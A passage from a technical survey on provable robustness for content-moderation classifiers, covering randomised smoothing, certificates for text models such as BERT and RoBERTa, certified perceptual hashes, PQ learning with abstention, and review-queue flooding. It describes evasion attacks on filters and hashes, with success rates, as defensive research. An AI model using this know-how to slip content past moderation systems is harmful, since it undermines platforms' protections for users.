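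For some classes the number of calls is far larger, and Montasser proves that this is unavoidable for a learner that can access the class only through the minimiser. For every $d$ there is a family of classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$. Any learner that makes fewer than $d^*$ calls has robust error above 20% on some class in the family, with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. At $d=20$ the learner needs about 2.1 million calls, whereas three calls to the non-robust minimiser are enough in ordinary learning.

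The proof constructs the class so that, after fewer than $d^*$ calls, there are still two texts with opposite correct labels for which each returned classifier gives the same answer on both, so no combination of these classifiers can tell the texts apart. Random relabelling of the texts hides which is which, so the learner can only guess, and the adversary can submit whichever text exposes a wrong guess.

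Even one call may take too much computation. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) study this problem for classifiers based on polynomials in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. A natural approach is to fit a polynomial to the labels and penalise the difference between its highest and lowest values within distance $r$ of each post. Computing these extremes is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P equals NP.

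Their algorithm, published in November 2026, avoids the computation by adding one variable. It looks for a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ in which $Q(x,0)$ fits the labels and $Q(x,r)$ and $Q(x,-r)$ stand in for the highest and lowest values within distance $r$. The main constraint is

$$\|\nabla_xQ(x,a)\|_2\le\partial_aQ(x,a).$$

If $Q$ rises at least as fast in $a$ as in any direction of $x$, then moving a post by a distance $r$ cannot raise $Q(x,0)$ above $Q(x,r)$ or lower it below $Q(x,-r)$. The gap between $Q(x,r)$ and $Q(x,-r)$ is therefore a safe bound on what the adversary can achieve. This constraint on how fast $Q$ rises is convex, so the algorithm can enforce it efficiently. It does so only approximately and on average, then smooths the polynomial to recover the bound.

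The guarantee requires normally distributed features and compares the result with classifiers that keep most posts away from their decision boundary. For such a classifier, the probability that a post lies within distance $r$ of the boundary is at most $Kr$ for every $r$. The algorithm returns a classifier for which this probability is of order $Kr$ at the chosen radius, and whose ordinary error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the comparison class. When $Kr$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$, the running time is

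$$D^{\tilde O(K^2/\varepsilon^2)},$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

This time nearly matches a known lower bound for learners that use the data only through estimated averages. The bound applies even if the classifier need not be robust, so under these assumptions robustness adds little to the computing time either. The time is still prohibitive. With $K=1$, an excess error of 10% and all hidden factors ignored, the exponent is 100, so training a filter with 1,000 features would take $10^{300}$ steps.

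## Certifying a classifier after training

A capacity bound has to cover every classifier that training might have produced, but a platform runs only one. Engineers can therefore train that classifier however they like and then measure its error on fresh posts. To measure robust error, they must also know whether any permitted alteration of a post leads to a wrong decision. Failed attacks cannot rule this out, since a better attack may succeed. A certificate can, because it gives a budget, computed for one prediction, within which no alteration changes the decision. If the decision on a post is right and the certificate covers the whole perturbation set, the post adds nothing to robust error.

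### Randomised smoothing

The standard way to get such certificates for large networks is randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it. Like bagging, it relies on a majority vote, but here a single classifier $f$ votes many times on noisy copies of the same input. For an image $x$ the procedure is as follows:

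1. Make 100 copies of the image, add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and run $f$ on each copy. Call the most frequent label $c$.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them $f$ labels $c$.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the label $c$. The bound is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$.
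4. If $p$ exceeds one half, certify the label $c$ for every image within Euclidean distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an evader with this budget could change 1,000 of them by about 5 levels out of 255.

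The proof asks how much damage a shift can do. If an evader moves the image by $\delta$, the noisy copies follow the same normal distribution, shifted by $\delta$. All we know about $f$ is that the region where it answers $c$ has probability at least $p$ before the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the region that loses most is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. After the shift its probability is

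$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves $c$ with at least 75% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 could bring it down to a tie.

This argument does not depend on how $f$ works internally, so it covers a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone cannot justify a larger radius. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's decisions, and the radius computed from the exact value of $p$ equals the distance to the decision boundary.

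The number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, $p$ is only 0.99993 at $\alpha=0.001$, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the picture. Engineers also have to adapt the training a little, because a network that has never seen noisy pictures labels them badly. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With noise of 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the pictures correctly, and 49% of the pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With noise of 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a radius of at least 3. These results, from 2019, were the first at this scale with a guarantee that cannot be improved.

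The certificate applies to the result of the vote, so a platform that wants the guarantee has to run the vote on live posts too. With few copies, the result is sometimes too close to call, and the program abstains. In the ImageNet test with noise of 0.25, it abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An evader who cannot change the winning label may still be able to push the vote close to a tie and force an abstention, so the platform must decide how to handle posts on which the program abstains.

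### Bounds propagated through the network

Another family of methods calculates with ranges instead of samples. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains interval bound propagation using a toy network whose three layers multiply their input by 2, 3 and 4. Negative results are set to zero after each of the first two layers. If an evader can move the input anywhere between $-1$ and 2, the first layer gives values between $-2$ and 4, or between 0 and 4 once negative values become zero. The second layer then gives 0 to 12 and the third 0 to 48. If the decision changes only at 50, no permitted alteration can change it.

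This certificate has no failure probability, and it takes about one pass through the network instead of 100,000. However, the ranges are often much too wide, because the calculation treats quantities as independent when they are not. Suppose two units both output the input $x$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated range is $-2$ to 2. The excess width accumulates over many layers until the ranges are too wide to certify anything. Linear bound propagation uses inequalities instead of ranges, which keeps track of some of these dependencies but takes more computation.

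In practice engineers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow, so they lose much of the freedom that certification after training was meant to offer. In *Position*, an assessment of their own field, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that these methods restrict the network's design and need more time and memory as it grows. Smoothing needs only enough memory to hold the model, and engineers can split the noisy copies across as many processors as they have.

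### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so smoothing a text classifier requires another kind of randomness. *SAFER* (2020) certified predictions against synonym substitution for any pretrained model, including the language model BERT. It took the permitted synonyms from a synonym network, which the paper describes as a heuristic choice. *CluCERT* (2025) applies word-level smoothing to large language models by masking random words and replacing them with words of similar meaning. A certificate that covers only substitutions does not apply if a user inserts even one extra word.

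*RS-Del* (2023) introduced certification by random deletion, and *CERT-ED* extended it from two classes to many and applied it to text. The method deletes each word of a post independently with probability $q$, classifies what remains, repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority label.

To see why this gives a certificate, suppose an evader replaces $r$ words. With probability $q^r$ the deletions remove all $r$ of them, and what remains is then the same text as if the evader had done nothing. The vote shares for the original and the altered post can therefore differ by at most $1-q^r$. With two classes, a label with a share of at least $p$ keeps its majority if

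$$q^r>\tfrac32-p .$$

At a deletion rate of 90% and a share of 0.95, the right side is 0.55. Since $0.9^5\approx0.59$ and $0.9^6\approx0.53$, the certified budget is five words. *CERT-ED* proves that the same budget holds for any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions.

The experiments used RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, with 4,000 shortened copies of each text for the certificate and a confidence level of 95%.

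| Data | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with *CERT-ED* | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

The loss of ordinary accuracy is small except on film reviews, where a single "not" can reverse the meaning. The deletion rate limits how large a certified budget can be. A vote share cannot exceed 1, so $q^r$ must be above one half, which allows three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and thirteen at 95%. The spam filter ran at 90%, so its median of six is the maximum possible, and a bound on its robust error at seven edits would be 100%. The film-review classifier ran at the same rate but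 reached a median of only two, because its votes were less one-sided. Raising the rate helps only with long texts, because at 95% a twenty-word comment keeps one word on average.

*AdaptDel* therefore makes the deletion rate depend on a text's length, so that roughly the same number of words remains in most texts of above-average length. This complicates the proof because an evader who adds words also changes the deletion rate, and the certificate must allow for the worst effect of that change on the vote. On four data sets, the mean certified budget rose by an average of more than 50%, and accuracy was at most two points below that of earlier smoothed classifiers.

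All these methods take a lot of computation to run. *CERT-ED* used 1,000 shortened copies for each prediction, so a platform with ten million posts a day would have to run its classifier ten billion times a day.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify robustness to single-character edits without sampling. They calculate the largest amount $G$ by which one edit can change the difference between two class scores. If the winning class leads by $2.5\,G$, two edits cannot overturn the decision. $G$ is a product with one factor for each layer of the network. Interval bounds work poorly here because they require fixed-length inputs, and because a box that covers replacing any one character with any other also covers every text of the same length.

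The certificate needs only one pass through the network, but it misses many robust predictions. On the news topics, a network with 74.80% accuracy had certified accuracy of 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried every possible one-character edit, up to about 86,000 for a single text, and found that the network was correct and robust on 62.07% of texts. The certificate therefore missed more than a third of these texts. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while the certificate took less than a hundredth of a second.

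This method lowers ordinary accuracy far more than smoothing does. On short film-review sentences, networks trained in the usual way were 86% to 89% accurate, but none of their predictions could be certified. Networks designed to keep $G$ small were 63% to 67% accurate, while always giving the same answer would score about 56%. The method covers convolutional networks, an older design, but not the transformers behind current language models. One reason is that a transformer's scores can change without limit relative to the change in its input. Another is that these models first group characters into tokens, and one edit can change the grouping.

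Short texts were also harder to certify. News items with a certificate averaged 259 characters, and those without one averaged 228. This is a problem for comment sections, where many posts are much shorter.

### Matching known images

Platforms find copies of known illegal images with perceptual hashes, which are short codes designed to be similar for images that look similar. Software compares each upload's code with those in a database and reports a match if the distance between two codes is below a threshold. Evasion here means altering a known image until its code is too far from the stored one to match. A collision is a false match between unrelated images.

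Yang and colleagues trained a network to imitate PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash, and added to the training loss an upper bound on how far an evader could shift the network's output. They tested it on 10,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The bounds proved that none of the photographs could evade matching if each pixel value changed by at most 8 levels out of 255. For a network given ordinary adversarial training with the same limit, the bounds proved this for only 0.01% of the photographs. Attacks under a different kind of limit than the one used in training evaded the adversarially trained network on 68.8% of photographs and the certified one on 1%.

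They repeated the test on 6,000 sexually explicit images and again certified all of them at 8 levels. Robustness did not make the hash worse at recognising images after ordinary changes such as cropping or compression. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 on average, compared with 0.80 for Apple's NeuralHash. Certifying the absence of collisions was harder, and was feasible only for a small network on handwritten digits, where 95% of images passed.

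Smoothing can protect a hash that is already in use. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) add fresh noise to both the upload and the stored image, compare their codes, and take a majority vote over many repetitions. They also make small changes to the stored image before the platform publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise. The average certified radius across eight hashes was about 0.3. For seven of them it was 0.2993, which suggests that nearly every image had reached the ceiling set by the noise level and the number of repetitions.

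Attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded 98.6% of the time against the unprotected hashes, 43.8% with smoothing alone and 11.8% with both measures. For known abuse images, 43.8% is the relevant figure because a platform does not publish the originals and so cannot alter them first. The protection also made one hash, SSCD, miss 23.6% of images after ordinary transformations, up from 0.5%, with the misses occurring mainly after cropping or rotation.

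Sun and colleagues also tested two of the certified hashes from *CertPHash*. The version modelled on Facebook's PDQ matched every pair of unrelated images in their test. Yang and colleagues had trained it on handwritten digits, which may explain why it failed on photographs. A hash that gives all images the same code can never lose a match, so its certificate against evasion would be perfect. Certified evasion rates therefore mean little without a collision rate on the same kind of images.

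### A bound from fresh posts

A classifier that ignores its input also has perfect certificates, but it cannot pass a test that counts only correct predictions. Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. This share directly gives a bound on robust error.

Suppose engineers have finished a classifier and fixed the budget. They then draw 10,000 fresh posts independently from $P$, have reviewers label them, and compute a certificate for each. Of these posts, 8,700 are certified correct and 1,300 (13%) are not. Let $\hat u$ be this second share, $m$ the number of fresh posts and $\delta$ the failure probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

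$$R_U(g;P)\;\le\;\hat u+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}+\alpha .$$

With $\delta=0.01$ the square root is 0.0152, so for certificates that cannot be wrong ($\alpha=0$) the robust error is at most about 14.5% with 99% confidence. An exact binomial calculation would give about 13.8%. Each smoothing certificate can fail with probability up to $\alpha$, which must be added to the bound. In the ImageNet experiments $\alpha$ is 0.001, which adds a tenth of a percentage point, and Cohen and colleagues leave it out of their figures as negligible. *CERT-ED* uses a 95% confidence level, which adds five points and raises the bound to 19.5%.

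The true robust error may be much lower, because the 1,300 posts include some that the method failed to certify even though no permitted alteration would get them past the classifier. In the news-topic experiment with character edits, such texts made up 23% of the sample.

The bound doesn't depend on the classifier's capacity or number of parameters, because the engineers fix the classifier before they draw the 10,000 posts, which makes each post a trial with an unknown chance of failure. The training posts don't have to be independent either, so the bound still holds if a campaign pasted the same text into the training data a thousand times.

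A bound computed from the training sample is much weaker. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) proves one that holds within a certified radius. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, in which the bound loosens as training moves the weights further from a distribution chosen in advance. The bound also grows with the norms of the weights in each layer. In the version for unaltered posts, the margin for 10,000 training posts and $\delta=0.01$ is about 16 percentage points even if training has not moved the weights. Jin and colleagues use the theory mainly to design a penalty on the weights that improves certified robustness, and the size of the bound matters less for that purpose.

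The held-out bound no longer holds as stated if engineers reuse the fresh posts for tuning. If they compare $N$ finished classifiers on the same posts and keep the best, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(N/\delta)$. For 1,000 candidates, the margin grows from 1.5 to 2.4 points, which is tolerable. The problem is worse if they read the 1,300 failures and add them to the training data. The next version may certify most of those posts but do no better on new ones, and there is no list of candidates to use in calculating a correction. The engineers then need another fresh sample.

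Engineers don't have to choose the budget beforehand. Each smoothing certificate has its own radius, and a stronger form of Hoeffding's inequality, due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, gives the same 1.5-point margin for all budgets at once, so engineers can draw the whole curve of robust error against budget from one sample. They still have to choose the kind of alteration and the amount of noise beforehand, and these choices determine where the curve reaches 100%.

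The same method works for violating posts alone if the sample contains only violating posts. The margin is 1.5 points with 10,000 posts and 6.8 points with 500.

### Budgets, norms and unlabelled posts

People who develop certificates acknowledge their limits. *Position*, co-written by Benjamin Rubinstein, who also worked on *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel*, says that certified regions are often too small to rule out changes nobody would notice, and that a certificate for one kind of budget may give little protection against another. For example, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 on a 224-by-224 colour image covers changing every pixel value by the same amount only if that amount is less than half a level out of 255. Rotating the image slightly can move it much further than 0.64. For text, *AdaptDel* concedes that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Whether real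 evaders stay within a few edits is a separate question.

Another objection from Cullen and colleagues concerns certificates for single predictions on live traffic, where the true label is unknown. A post that has already evaded the filter can have a certificate too, which then guarantees that similar posts would also get through. A moderator who sees a certificate next to a live decision therefore can't tell from it whether the decision is correct. This objection doesn't apply to the held-out bound, because reviewers have labelled every post in the sample. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to work out how much they need to change a post, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A platform could follow this advice and still publish its overall certified accuracy.

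The held-out bound also applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. If engineers draw the 10,000 posts in March, the 14.5% figure applies to March's traffic, and to June's only if the traffic has changed little since.

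## Guarantees that allow the classifier to abstain

A classifier trained in March can keep a guarantee in June if it may abstain on some of June's posts and pass them to human reviewers. This approach needs no perturbation set. Users may submit a lightly reworded post or something unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier only has to be right about the posts it classifies. It could achieve that by abstaining on every post, so a useful guarantee also limits how often it abstains.

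### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a model called PQ learning. The learner receives $n$ labelled posts from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled posts from $Q$, which may be any distribution. Here $Q$ describes posts as users submit them, after any rewording. One rule $f$, from a known class of VC dimension $d$, gives the correct label under both distributions. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of posts that it will answer, and the model makes two promises, that both of these numbers are small:

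$$\mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_Q[h(X)\ne f(X),\ X\in S],\qquad \mathrm{ref}_P=\Pr_P[X\notin S].$$

The second number, $\mathrm{ref}_P$, is the refusal rate on ordinary posts, meaning posts from $P$. No method can guarantee few refusals under $Q$, because live traffic might be entirely new. The refusal rate on live traffic is at most $\mathrm{ref}_P+\tau$, where $\tau$ again measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Another bound applies to familiar material. If every kind of post is at most twice as common in June as in March, a refusal rate of 1% under $P$ becomes at most 2% in June.

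The learner needs the unlabelled live posts because an evader who finds a single mistake can submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, and only the number of copies is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this kind of attack with handwritten letters. Half of their test images were near-copies of a few misclassified images, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a method that learns when to abstain from training data alone, had an error rate of 77% on this test set. A simple version of their own method, which refuses images that a second classifier can distinguish from the training images, made few errors and refused few images.

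### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when some classifier in the class fits all the labels:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled posts in the usual way, and let $S$ contain every possible post.
2. Search the class for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on all training posts and disagrees with it on as many live posts in $S$ as possible.
3. If they disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the live posts, stop. Otherwise remove from $S$ everything on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and return to step 2.

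Suppose the word "airdrop" never occurs in the training data but appears in 4% of June's posts, and the trained filter allows those posts. A second filter with the same weights, plus a large weight on "airdrop", agrees with the first on every training post but removes every post containing the new word. The training data doesn't show which filter is right, so with $\varepsilon=1\%$ Rejectron abstains on these posts. It would also abstain if the new word were harmless, such as the title of a popular film.

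The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. The correct rule $f$ is one of the classifiers in the search, and it agrees with $h$ on every training post. If $h$'s errors in $S$ made up more than $\varepsilon$ of all live posts, the search would find a disagreement at least that large and continue.

Refusals are rare on ordinary posts because Rejectron never refuses a training post, and new posts from $P$ resemble those. How well this holds for new posts depends on the capacity of the possible sets $S$. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the live posts, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and $S$ depends on about $1/\varepsilon$ classifiers. The capacity of the possible sets is therefore about $d/\varepsilon$, which gives a refusal rate of at most about $d/(n\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer errors and more refusals,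 and the two balance when $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Theorem 5.2 gives the exact version. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q\le2\varepsilon^*,\qquad \mathrm{ref}_P\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Ordinary learning has the faster rate $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than a constant factor.

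A similar theorem covers an evader who knows the training data, the trained classifier and the algorithm, and who can rewrite any number of posts in a batch in any way. This guarantee is possible because Rejectron chooses $S$ only after the batch arrives. Unaltered posts that Rejectron refuses to classify still make up at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the batch.

### From a refusal rate to a review load

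For moderation, the refusal rate determines how many reviewers a platform needs. Take a keyword filter with $d=1{,}000$, a platform with ten million ordinary posts a day, and reviewers who spend one minute on each post in eight-hour shifts. With $\delta=0.05$, the theorem gives these limits:

| Labelled posts, and as many unlabelled | Errors on live posts | Refusals on ordinary posts | Reviews per day | Reviewers |
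|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% | 34% | 3.4 million | 7,100 |
| 10 million | 23% | 12% | 1.2 million | 2,400 |
| 100 million | 7.8% | 3.9% | 390,000 | 810 |
| 10 billion | 0.9% | 0.4% | 44,000 | 91 |

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector of offensive images once a day and flagging its refusals for inspection. On this platform, a daily run covers only ten million live posts. Their lower bound for batches depends on the smaller of the numbers of labelled and live posts, so more labels cannot bring the sum of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt{1000/10^7}=1\%$.

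A refusal rate of 1% would mean 100,000 reviews a day. If 0.5% of posts break the rules, only 50,000 posts a day do, so at least half of the reviews would go to posts that the rules allow. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. At that volume, a 1% refusal rate would mean 20 million reviews a day, or one every 22 seconds for each reviewer working eight hours a day with no days off.

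The burden on users may also be uneven. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may abstain more often for some groups than for others, and that designers could use abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data.

### Testing the whole batch

A platform could instead check the day's traffic as a whole before relying on the classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that either rejects the entire batch of live posts or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it returns has error at most $\varepsilon$ on live posts. The learner must also accept with high probability when live posts follow the same distribution as training posts.

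One such test compares the average of every product of up to $k$ features between live and training posts. For example, it compares how often "free" occurs and how often "free" and "crypto" occur together. If any average differs too much, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its decision.

The proof applies to classes in which every classifier lies between two such polynomials whose average squared difference on the training distribution is small. That squared difference is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages of products of features. When these averages on live posts match those on the training distribution, the two polynomials stay close on live posts, and the fitted polynomial remains accurate there.

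If the test rejects, the platform has no guarantee for any post that day, whereas a PQ learner would still classify posts that resemble its training data. The definition also allows the test to reject after the slightest change in traffic. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for a stricter version, in which the learner must also accept traffic that is merely close to the training distribution.

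Learning to reject whole batches and learning to refuse single posts are equally hard computationally when the training distribution may be anything. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any learner that rejects batches into one that refuses single posts. A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference between live and training posts. The conversion applies this learner repeatedly to smaller regions of the space of posts to isolate those that contain almost only live posts. The resulting learner refuses posts in those regions.

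### Posts that arrive one at a time

In both models, the learner needs a batch of live posts before it can classify any of them. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider this unrealistic for many uses and let $T$ posts arrive one at a time. Some are independent draws from $P$, an adversary injects the rest, and the learner does not know which are which. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts as one only if the post came from $P$. The correct labels still all follow one rule in the class.

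Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, published nearly optimal bounds in November 2026. If the learner knows $P$, then for any $b>0$ it can achieve

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+b)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{abstentions on ordinary posts}]\le\frac{2T}{b}.$$

With $d=1{,}000$, ten million posts and $b=T$, this allows about 56,000 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on ordinary posts. Over a year of 3.65 billion posts, the limit on mistakes rises only to about 77,000, however many posts the adversary injects.

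The learner keeps all classifiers that are consistent with the mistakes it has made so far, and measures their remaining disagreement by

$$\Theta=\sum_{k=0}^{d}b^k\rho_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the probability that these classifiers can label $k$ random ordinary posts in every possible way. For each new post it calculates what $\Theta$ would become under either label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake reduces $\Theta$ by at least a quarter. Since $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1+b)^d$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is limited. An ordinary post triggers an abstention with probability at most $2/b$.

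No platform knows $P$ exactly, and the bounds are much weaker without that knowledge. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that the total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must then be at least of order $\sqrt T$, even for a class of VC dimension 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension, with a total of about $T^{3/4}$. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this total to order $\sqrt{dT}$ and proved that this order cannot be improved. Ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 mistakes and wrongful abstentions a day in the example, or 1% of posts.

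This result assumes that the adversary chooses all injected posts in advance, but real evaders see what the platform removes and adjust. Against such adversaries, the bound of Blanchard and colleagues for a linear filter with $p$ features includes a term of order $p^5\log^5T$. With 1,000 features, that term is more than $10^{15}$, so the bound is uninformative for ten million posts.

The feedback in these models also differs from that in moderation. The learner receives the correct label after every post or, in a harder variant, only after posts it classifies. In moderation, reviewers label the posts the classifier abstains on, while most posts it decides alone never get a label. The algorithms learn from their mistakes, so the platform would have to find these mistakes through appeals, user reports or extra labelling.

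### Flooding the review queue

The sequential model has no penalty for abstaining on an injected post, and Yu and Blanchard consider this lack of a penalty essentially necessary for any meaningful guarantee. A platform, however, has to pay for each review. Suppose its reviewers can handle 100,000 posts a day, just enough to cover the 1% of ordinary posts that the classifier refuses. If an evader adds a million strange posts and the classifier refuses them all, the queue becomes eleven times as long, and reviewers get through only 9% of it in a day.

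The theorems partly address this problem, because the flood does not raise the limit on errors or on refusals of ordinary posts. The platform can also apply a default rule to refused posts, as Yu and Blanchard envisage for content moderation. Holding these posts until they are reviewed keeps the flood from readers but also delays up to 100,000 ordinary posts, while publishing them immediately lets the evader through.

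Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that admits a post to the review queue only if the expected harm of deciding without a reviewer outweighs the delay that the post would cause to others. In simulations it did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. But the classifier then decides the posts that are not admitted, and the PQ bound no longer covers its errors on them.

### The cost of deciding what to refuse

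At $\varepsilon=1\%$, Rejectron may need 100 training runs after the first, and each must find the exact best classifier in the class, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Testing moments avoids exact training, but with 1,000 features and $k=4$ it already requires computing 42 billion averages.

The efficient algorithms also assume a convenient training distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues greatly speed up PQ learning for filters that remove a post if it matches any of a list of word combinations, but their result assumes that every keyword occurs in half of all posts, independently of the others. Most real keywords are rare. Even under that assumption, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that testable learning takes time exponential in the number of features for monotone filters, in which adding a keyword can never turn a removal into an approval.

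Some assumption about the training data seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that without one, testable learning of linear filters is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory that most researchers believe to be intractable. They also show that a learner can avoid this difficulty and learn linear filters efficiently in the PQ model if it may request labels for examples of its own choosing before it sees live traffic. A platform could ask reviewers to label invented posts, but the feature values the learner chooses may not correspond to any readable text.

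Training one extra classifier to tell live posts from training posts takes far less computation. Goldwasser and colleagues think this may be adequate in some applications, but it has no general guarantee.

### When no rule fits both distributions

The bounds so far require a single classifier in the class to be correct under both $P$ and $Q$. Goldwasser and colleagues defend this assumption for illegal images, where legality under US law depends only on the image itself. The assumption is less safe for posts, because platforms change their rules. If a platform bans in May what it allowed in March, the affected posts still look like training posts, so the classifier labels them incorrectly instead of abstaining.

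Small imperfections are also expensive. If the best available classifier has an error of up to $\eta$ under each distribution, no PQ learner can guarantee that errors and refusals are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% for $\eta=2\%$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the sharpest known upper bound. Let $e_P$ and $e_Q$ be the errors of the classifier with the lowest combined error, $e_{\min}$ the lowest possible error on training data, and $r$ the permitted refusal rate. Then

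$$\mathrm{err}_Q\le e_Q+\frac{e_P+e_{\min}}{r}+\varepsilon .$$

If all three errors are 1%, a refusal rate of 10% gives a bound of 21% plus $\varepsilon$. Doubling the refusal rate to 20% lowers the bound to 11% plus $\varepsilon$, in exchange for two million reviews a day.

Testable learning has a milder penalty. Its usual bound is $\lambda+e_{\min}+\varepsilon$, where $\lambda=e_P+e_Q$. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes $e_{\min}$, which lowers the bound in the example from 3% to 2%, ignoring $\varepsilon$. Some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable, and Stavropoulos notes that estimating $\lambda$ generally requires labels from live traffic.

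A platform that can obtain such labels can instead measure the error directly on a fresh sample. The abstention theorems are more useful where labelling is impossible, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' example of private messages, where a platform may have only public messages to train on. But the platform then cannot check whether $\lambda$ is small.

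## Do the theorems hold for trained neural networks?

Most of the guarantees so far assume either a linear score or a learner that finds the best classifier in its class. Moderation platforms run deep networks, in which each of many layers multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation. For such networks, the exact equality between robust training and a norm penalty becomes an upper bound. Training finds neither the worst alteration of each post nor the best weights, and the loss it minimises can rank classifiers differently from robust error. The held-out bound avoids these problems because it applies to a network that has already been trained, but any theorem that predicts robust error from the training sample must account for them.

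### One norm for every layer

Theorem 3.30 of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues extends their Wasserstein bound to networks. Take a network with $K$ layers and weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$, and suppose that no activation changes by more than its input does. This is true of the common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With labels fixed,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\eta}\mathbb E_Q[L]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(x_i,y_i)+\eta\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)\prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|,$$

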